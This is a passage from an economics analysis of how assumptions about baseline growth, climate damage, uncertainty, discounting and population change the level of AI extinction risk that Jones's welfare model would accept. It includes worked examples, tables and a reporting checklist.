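On most estimates, climate damage changes the baseline much less than assuming slowing rather than steady growth does. A fall in growth from 2 to 1 percent raises the cutoff from 4.9 to 7.3 percent, whereas the OECD's middle curve raises it only to 5.1 percent. Given the evidence for level effects and the warming now expected, the most reasonable central estimate is that climate change reduces growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

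The high estimates are too well supported to ignore, and they raise the cutoff about half as much as the slowdown does. On Bilal and Känzig's own, hotter warming path, climate change reduces growth by 1 percentage point a year, as much as the slowdown does. Climate change also matters more if growth is already slow, because people are further from the utility ceiling. If baseline growth is 1 percent, losing 0.1 percentage points raises the cutoff from 7.3 to 7.6 percent, and losing 0.6 points raises it to 9.4 percent.

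## How should a model handle uncertainty about the baseline?

Most of the cutoffs so far assume that growth stays at one rate forever and that everyone knows this rate in advance. A modeller can let growth vary over time by putting a whole path of consumption into Jones's formula, and can account for uncertainty by assigning a probability to each of several paths.

### Paths that change over time

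With γ at 2, a year of life at consumption c has a utility of 7 − 1/c, so 1/c is the shortfall from the ceiling. For any path, the discounted total of these shortfalls is

S = sum over all future years of e^(−0.02t)/c(t).

Welfare is 350 − S without AI and 341.7 with 10 percent growth, so the cutoff is (S − 8.3)/341.7. The table applies this formula to four growth paths. The two paths with slowing growth start at 2 percent and use the idea production function with λ = 1 and β = 3. The last column repeats the calculation for a very patient planner. The table's figures are new calculations, except for the two constant-growth figures in the middle column. The other worked examples in this section are also new.

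| Path without AI | Cutoff at an effective discount rate of 2 percent | Cutoff at 0.2 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Steady 2 percent growth | 4.9 percent | 1.0 percent |
| Growth fades, population constant | 7.8 percent | 5.4 percent |
| Growth fades, population falls 1 percent a year | 8.3 percent | 7.8 percent |
| No growth from today | 12.2 percent | 14.0 percent |

In the third row, Jones's model has living standards level off at about 1.9 times today's. Yet the cutoff is much closer to the cutoff for a constant population, where incomes rise without limit, than to the one for no growth at all. This is because half the weight of all future welfare falls in the next 35 years, and by then people on this path are already 40 percent richer than today.

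A cruder example separates the date of stagnation from everything else. Suppose growth runs at 2 percent for T years and then stops dead. The cutoff exceeds the steady-growth figure by

7.3 × e^(−0.04T) percentage points.

The cutoff is 9.8 percent if growth stops after 10 years, 7.6 percent after 25, 5.9 percent after 50, and 5.0 percent after a century. Stagnation's effect on the cutoff halves with every 17 years of delay, because later years count for less and because people who have had longer to get rich lose less when growth ends. Distant stagnation matters more to a planner who discounts at 0.2 percent, for whom an end to growth after 50 years raises the cutoff from 1.0 to 5.4 percent.

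### Average the welfare, not the growth rates

If the planner maximises expected welfare, the model should average welfare across the possible baselines, not growth rates or incomes. Suppose growth without AI will be either zero or 2 percent for ever, with an even chance of each. Welfare is 300 with no growth and 325 with 2 percent growth, so expected welfare is 312.5 and the cutoff is 8.5 percent. Using the average growth rate of 1 percent instead gives welfare of 316.7 and a cutoff of 7.3 percent. That cutoff is too low because moving from 1 percent growth to zero lowers welfare by more than moving from 1 to 2 percent raises it. Averaging the two income paths gives an even lower cutoff, 6.5 percent, because the 2 percent world dominates average income in later centuries while adding little to average utility.

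Uncertainty therefore acts like slower growth. The even chance of zero or 2 percent growth is equivalent to certain growth of 0.67 percent, or only 0.17 percent at a discount rate of 0.2 percent. The patient planner's cutoff is then 7.5 percent, compared with 2.1 percent when growth is certain to be 1 percent. With logarithmic utility, the average growth rate gives the correct answer, because welfare is linear in the growth rate when that rate is constant over time.

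If the AI future is the same in every case, a modeller can average the cutoffs. Each ten percentage points of probability moved from steady growth to no growth adds 0.7 points to the average. Uncertainty centred near 2 percent growth matters less. Equal weights on Müller and his co-authors' median for the frontier and the two ends of their two-thirds range give an average cutoff of 5.5 percent, compared with 5.1 percent for the median alone.

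Jones's formula can fail if the baseline includes very bad growth paths. In the lowest percentile of the survey by Rennert and colleagues, income per person shrinks by 0.6 percent a year. If that lasted for ever, utility in the formula would turn negative after about 320 years, when consumption fell below a seventh of today's American level. At a discount rate of 0.2 percent, total discounted utility would then be minus infinity, and even a tiny probability of this path would make the planner accept any risk short of certain extinction. The formula fails for very poor people today for the same reason. The modeller should either set a minimum level of consumption or let the decline end at some date.

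### What economists learned from discounting

Economists faced the same averaging problem when valuing the distant effects of climate policy. Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, considered a planner who doesn't know what interest rate will prevail in later centuries. If the rate is equally likely to be 1 or 5 percent, a dollar received in 100 years is worth 37 cents today at 1 percent and less than 1 cent at 5 percent, or about 19 cents on average. The single rate that gives 19 cents is 1.7 percent, well below the 3 percent average of the two rates. Over longer periods, this rate falls towards 1 percent because compounding shrinks the high-rate case's share of the average value towards zero.

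Baseline growth behaves the same way when γ is 2, because the shortfall after t years of growth at rate g is e^(−gt), which has the form of a discount factor. If growth is equally likely to be zero or 2 percent, the expected shortfall after 50 years equals the shortfall under constant growth of 0.76 percent. After 200 years, the equivalent constant rate is 0.34 percent, because the slowest path has more influence on the expected shortfall at longer horizons.

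The averaging rule was in dispute for some years. Christian Gollier pointed out that one could instead average the future values of a dollar invested today. In the example above, a dollar grows to $2.72 or to $148 over the century. The average of these corresponds to a rate of 4.3 percent, which climbs towards 5 percent over longer periods. The two methods look equally sensible but give opposite advice. Gollier and Weitzman (2009) resolved the conflict in *How Should the Distant Future be Discounted When Discount Rates are Uncertain?* by weighting each case by the value of an extra dollar to the people living in it. The two methods then agree, and the rate falls over time towards the lowest possible one. If utility is logarithmic, Weitzman's original average is exactly right. Freeman (2010) showed that averaging future sums of money can even lead a planner to reject projects that raise expected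 utility.

A model that averages welfare avoids this trap, because utility already reflects what extra consumption is worth to richer and poorer people.

Random good and bad years partly cancel out, but a mistake about the trend compounds for as long as the trend lasts. *Evaluation of long-dated assets* (Gollier, 2015) found that uncertainty about the trend leaves the discount rate for the near future unchanged and lowers it for the distant future, at least for payments that don't depend on how rich people become. A modeller who represents uncertainty only as yearly noise around a fixed 2 percent therefore leaves out uncertainty about the trend, which matters most for a long forecast.

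### Does the discount rate change with the baseline?

Whether the discount rate should change when the economy grows more slowly depends on what the modeller is discounting. Jones discounts welfare, so his 2 percent rate doesn't have to change, and the tables above hold it fixed.

Studies that count costs and benefits in money use a different rate, which economists usually take from the Ramsey rule:

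discount rate for money = discount rate for welfare + γ × growth of consumption per person.

The discount rate includes the second term because richer people value an extra dollar less. With Jones's 2 percent for the first term and γ at 2, the rate is 6 percent if growth is 2 percent and 4 percent if growth is 1 percent. A gain of $1,000 in 50 years is worth about $50 today at 6 percent and $135 at 4 percent. Lowering the growth forecast to 1 percent but still discounting at 6 percent would therefore undervalue the gain by almost two thirds. If growth has an even chance of being zero or 2 percent, the gain is worth $209, compared with $135 if growth is sure to be 1 percent.

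In *Valuing a sustainable future under uncertainty*, Gollier (2010) leaves out impatience and sets the discount rate at twice the growth rate. He notes that France discounted public projects at 4 percent for the first 30 years and 2 percent after that, and he justifies a declining rate on the grounds that the distant future is more uncertain. In *A Discounting Rule for the Social Cost of Carbon*, Newell, Pizer and Prest chose the two parameters of the Ramsey rule to fit both market interest rates and the uncertainty about growth. Rennert and his co-authors likewise use parameters consistent with their growth projections, so that a dollar of climate damage counts for more where people turn out poorer.

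The Ramsey rule is unsuitable for valuing transformative AI itself because it applies only to changes that are small compared with the economy. If consumption grows by 10 percent a year and the modeller discounts the extra dollars at 6 percent, their present value is infinite, even though Jones's formula gives a welfare gain of only about 5 percent. Using the 6 percent rate in that formula would count diminishing returns twice and raise the steady-growth cutoff from 4.9 to 5.7 percent.

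### Would a slow baseline also mean slow AI growth?

The tables above hold growth with AI at 10 percent, whatever the growth rate without AI. This is hard to defend if growth slows because ideas are hard to find, since an AI researcher would face the same difficulty. Jones notes that in semi-endogenous theory, going from 2 to 10 percent growth requires research effort to grow at least five times as fast. Suppose AI makes research effort grow exactly five times as fast. If ideas are twice as hard to find, growth without AI is 1 percent instead of 2, and growth with AI is 5 percent instead of 10.

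| Baseline growth | Cutoff if AI growth is always 10 percent | Cutoff if AI growth is five times the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 4.9 percent | 4.9 percent |
| 1 percent | 7.3 percent | 5.7 percent |
| 0.5 percent | 9.3 percent | 5.4 percent |

Most of the effect of a slower baseline disappears in the last column because people need faster growth more, but AI produces less of it.

The column that applies depends on why growth slows. If it slows because there are too few researchers, AI could replace the missing ones, and 10 percent may remain a reasonable figure. The case for AI is therefore stronger when human research effort stops growing as the population levels off than when β is high, even if the baseline is the same.

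The correlation between baseline growth and AI growth matters for a table of scenarios like this one, but not always for a single averaged cutoff. A planner who must decide before knowing the growth rates needs only the average welfare with AI and the average welfare without it. If baselines of 1 and 2 percent are equally likely, and so are AI growth rates of 5 and 10 percent, the cutoff is 5.3 percent regardless of how the rates are correlated.

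The planner could benefit from learning more before deciding. Suppose baseline growth is equally likely to be zero or 2 percent, AI growth is 10 percent, and the extinction risk is 7 percent. The averaged cutoff is 8.5 percent, so the planner adopts the AI, which is a mistake if baseline growth is 2 percent. Waiting ten years and learning the true baseline would raise expected welfare by about 0.6 percent compared with adopting at once. This is an upper limit on the value of what the planner could learn by waiting, because ten more years of growth data would settle very little. Müller and his co-authors found that even more than a century of data hardly narrows the range for the trend.

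Jones suspects a second correlation, in which the worlds with the most growth to gain from AI are also the riskiest. Suppose AI is equally likely to be powerful, bringing 10 percent growth, or modest, bringing 3 percent. If all the extinction risk comes with the powerful version, the highest acceptable average risk is 3.2 percent when γ is 2, the same as if both versions were equally risky. With logarithmic utility, it falls from 24 to 20 percent, because a catastrophe then destroys the futures that contribute most to the average.

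### Fewer people as well as poorer ones

The 8.3 percent cutoff for the stagnating path accounts for the slower supply of ideas but not for the smaller population. A planner who adds up everyone's welfare should count both, and the outcome depends almost entirely on whether AI would change the population.

If the population falls by 1 percent a year with or without AI, the effective discount rate rises from 2 to 3 percent in both futures and the cutoff barely changes, to 8.0 percent. If AI would keep the population constant, perhaps by giving parents more time and money, the cutoff rises to 39 percent. Stagnation explains little of that increase, since a shrinking population whose income kept growing by 2 percent a year would give a cutoff of 38 percent. The planner accepts the risk for the sake of additional people, because this formula has no diminishing returns to adding people. An AI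 that raised population growth to 1 percent a year would justify a risk of 53 percent even against an ordinary baseline of 2 percent income growth and a constant population.

A planner who cares about average welfare would stay at 8.3 percent in every case where income stagnates. Since the effect of AI on births is unknown, the sensible default is to use the same population path in both futures and report any change in it separately. Otherwise, the conclusion of a model meant to study economic growth may result from an assumption about the birth rate.

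### If nobody agrees on the probabilities

Averaging requires probabilities, and economists who accept the same data still disagree about how likely stagnation is. A modeller can instead look for conclusions that hold on every path they can't rule out. With γ at 2 and a discount rate of 2 percent, a planner should adopt the AI on all four paths in the first table if the risk is below 4.9 percent, and decline it on all four if the risk is above 12.2 percent. The choice of baseline changes the decision only when the risk is between those figures. If zero growth from today seems too pessimistic to include, the upper figure falls to 8.3 percent.

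Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, plans for the worst plausible value of another unknown, the productivity of AI safety research. A regulator in the model promises to cap both the monthly risk of catastrophe and the delay to AI development, and must be able to keep both promises at the lowest productivity it can't exclude. At that productivity, one policy in the paper's illustrative scenario cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 8 percent, and customers lose 13 percent of five years of AI services. Gan reports the risk and the lost services separately and never converts one into the other. The analysis therefore doesn't need a growth baseline, but it also can't show whether the reduction in risk is worth what customers give up.

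### What to report

A reader can check or replace a baseline only if the modeller describes it fully. A short statement should cover the following points.

- Growth per person: the rate for each period, whether it refers to output or consumption, and the population growth that goes with it.
- Horizon: the year in which the evidence or forecast ends, and the growth assumed afterwards.
- Country coverage: whether the path is for the United States, a group of rich countries or the world, and for the world, whether incomes are at purchasing power parity and how the countries are weighted.
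- AI content: which AI tools stay in use and what they add. O'Neill and colleagues do this clearly in their scenario of widespread adoption, where AI adds 7 percent to world output over ten years and growth then returns to 2.07 percent.
- Climate damages: whether the path already includes them, and for how much warming. Kelleher and Wagner warn that damage drives a growing wedge between output and consumption, so growth in output is a poor substitute for growth in consumption here.
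- Sensitivity: the cutoff for at least three paths, such as steady growth, a gradual slowdown and eventual stagnation, at both an ordinary and a very low discount rate. For each path, the modeller should state whether AI growth and population change along with the baseline.
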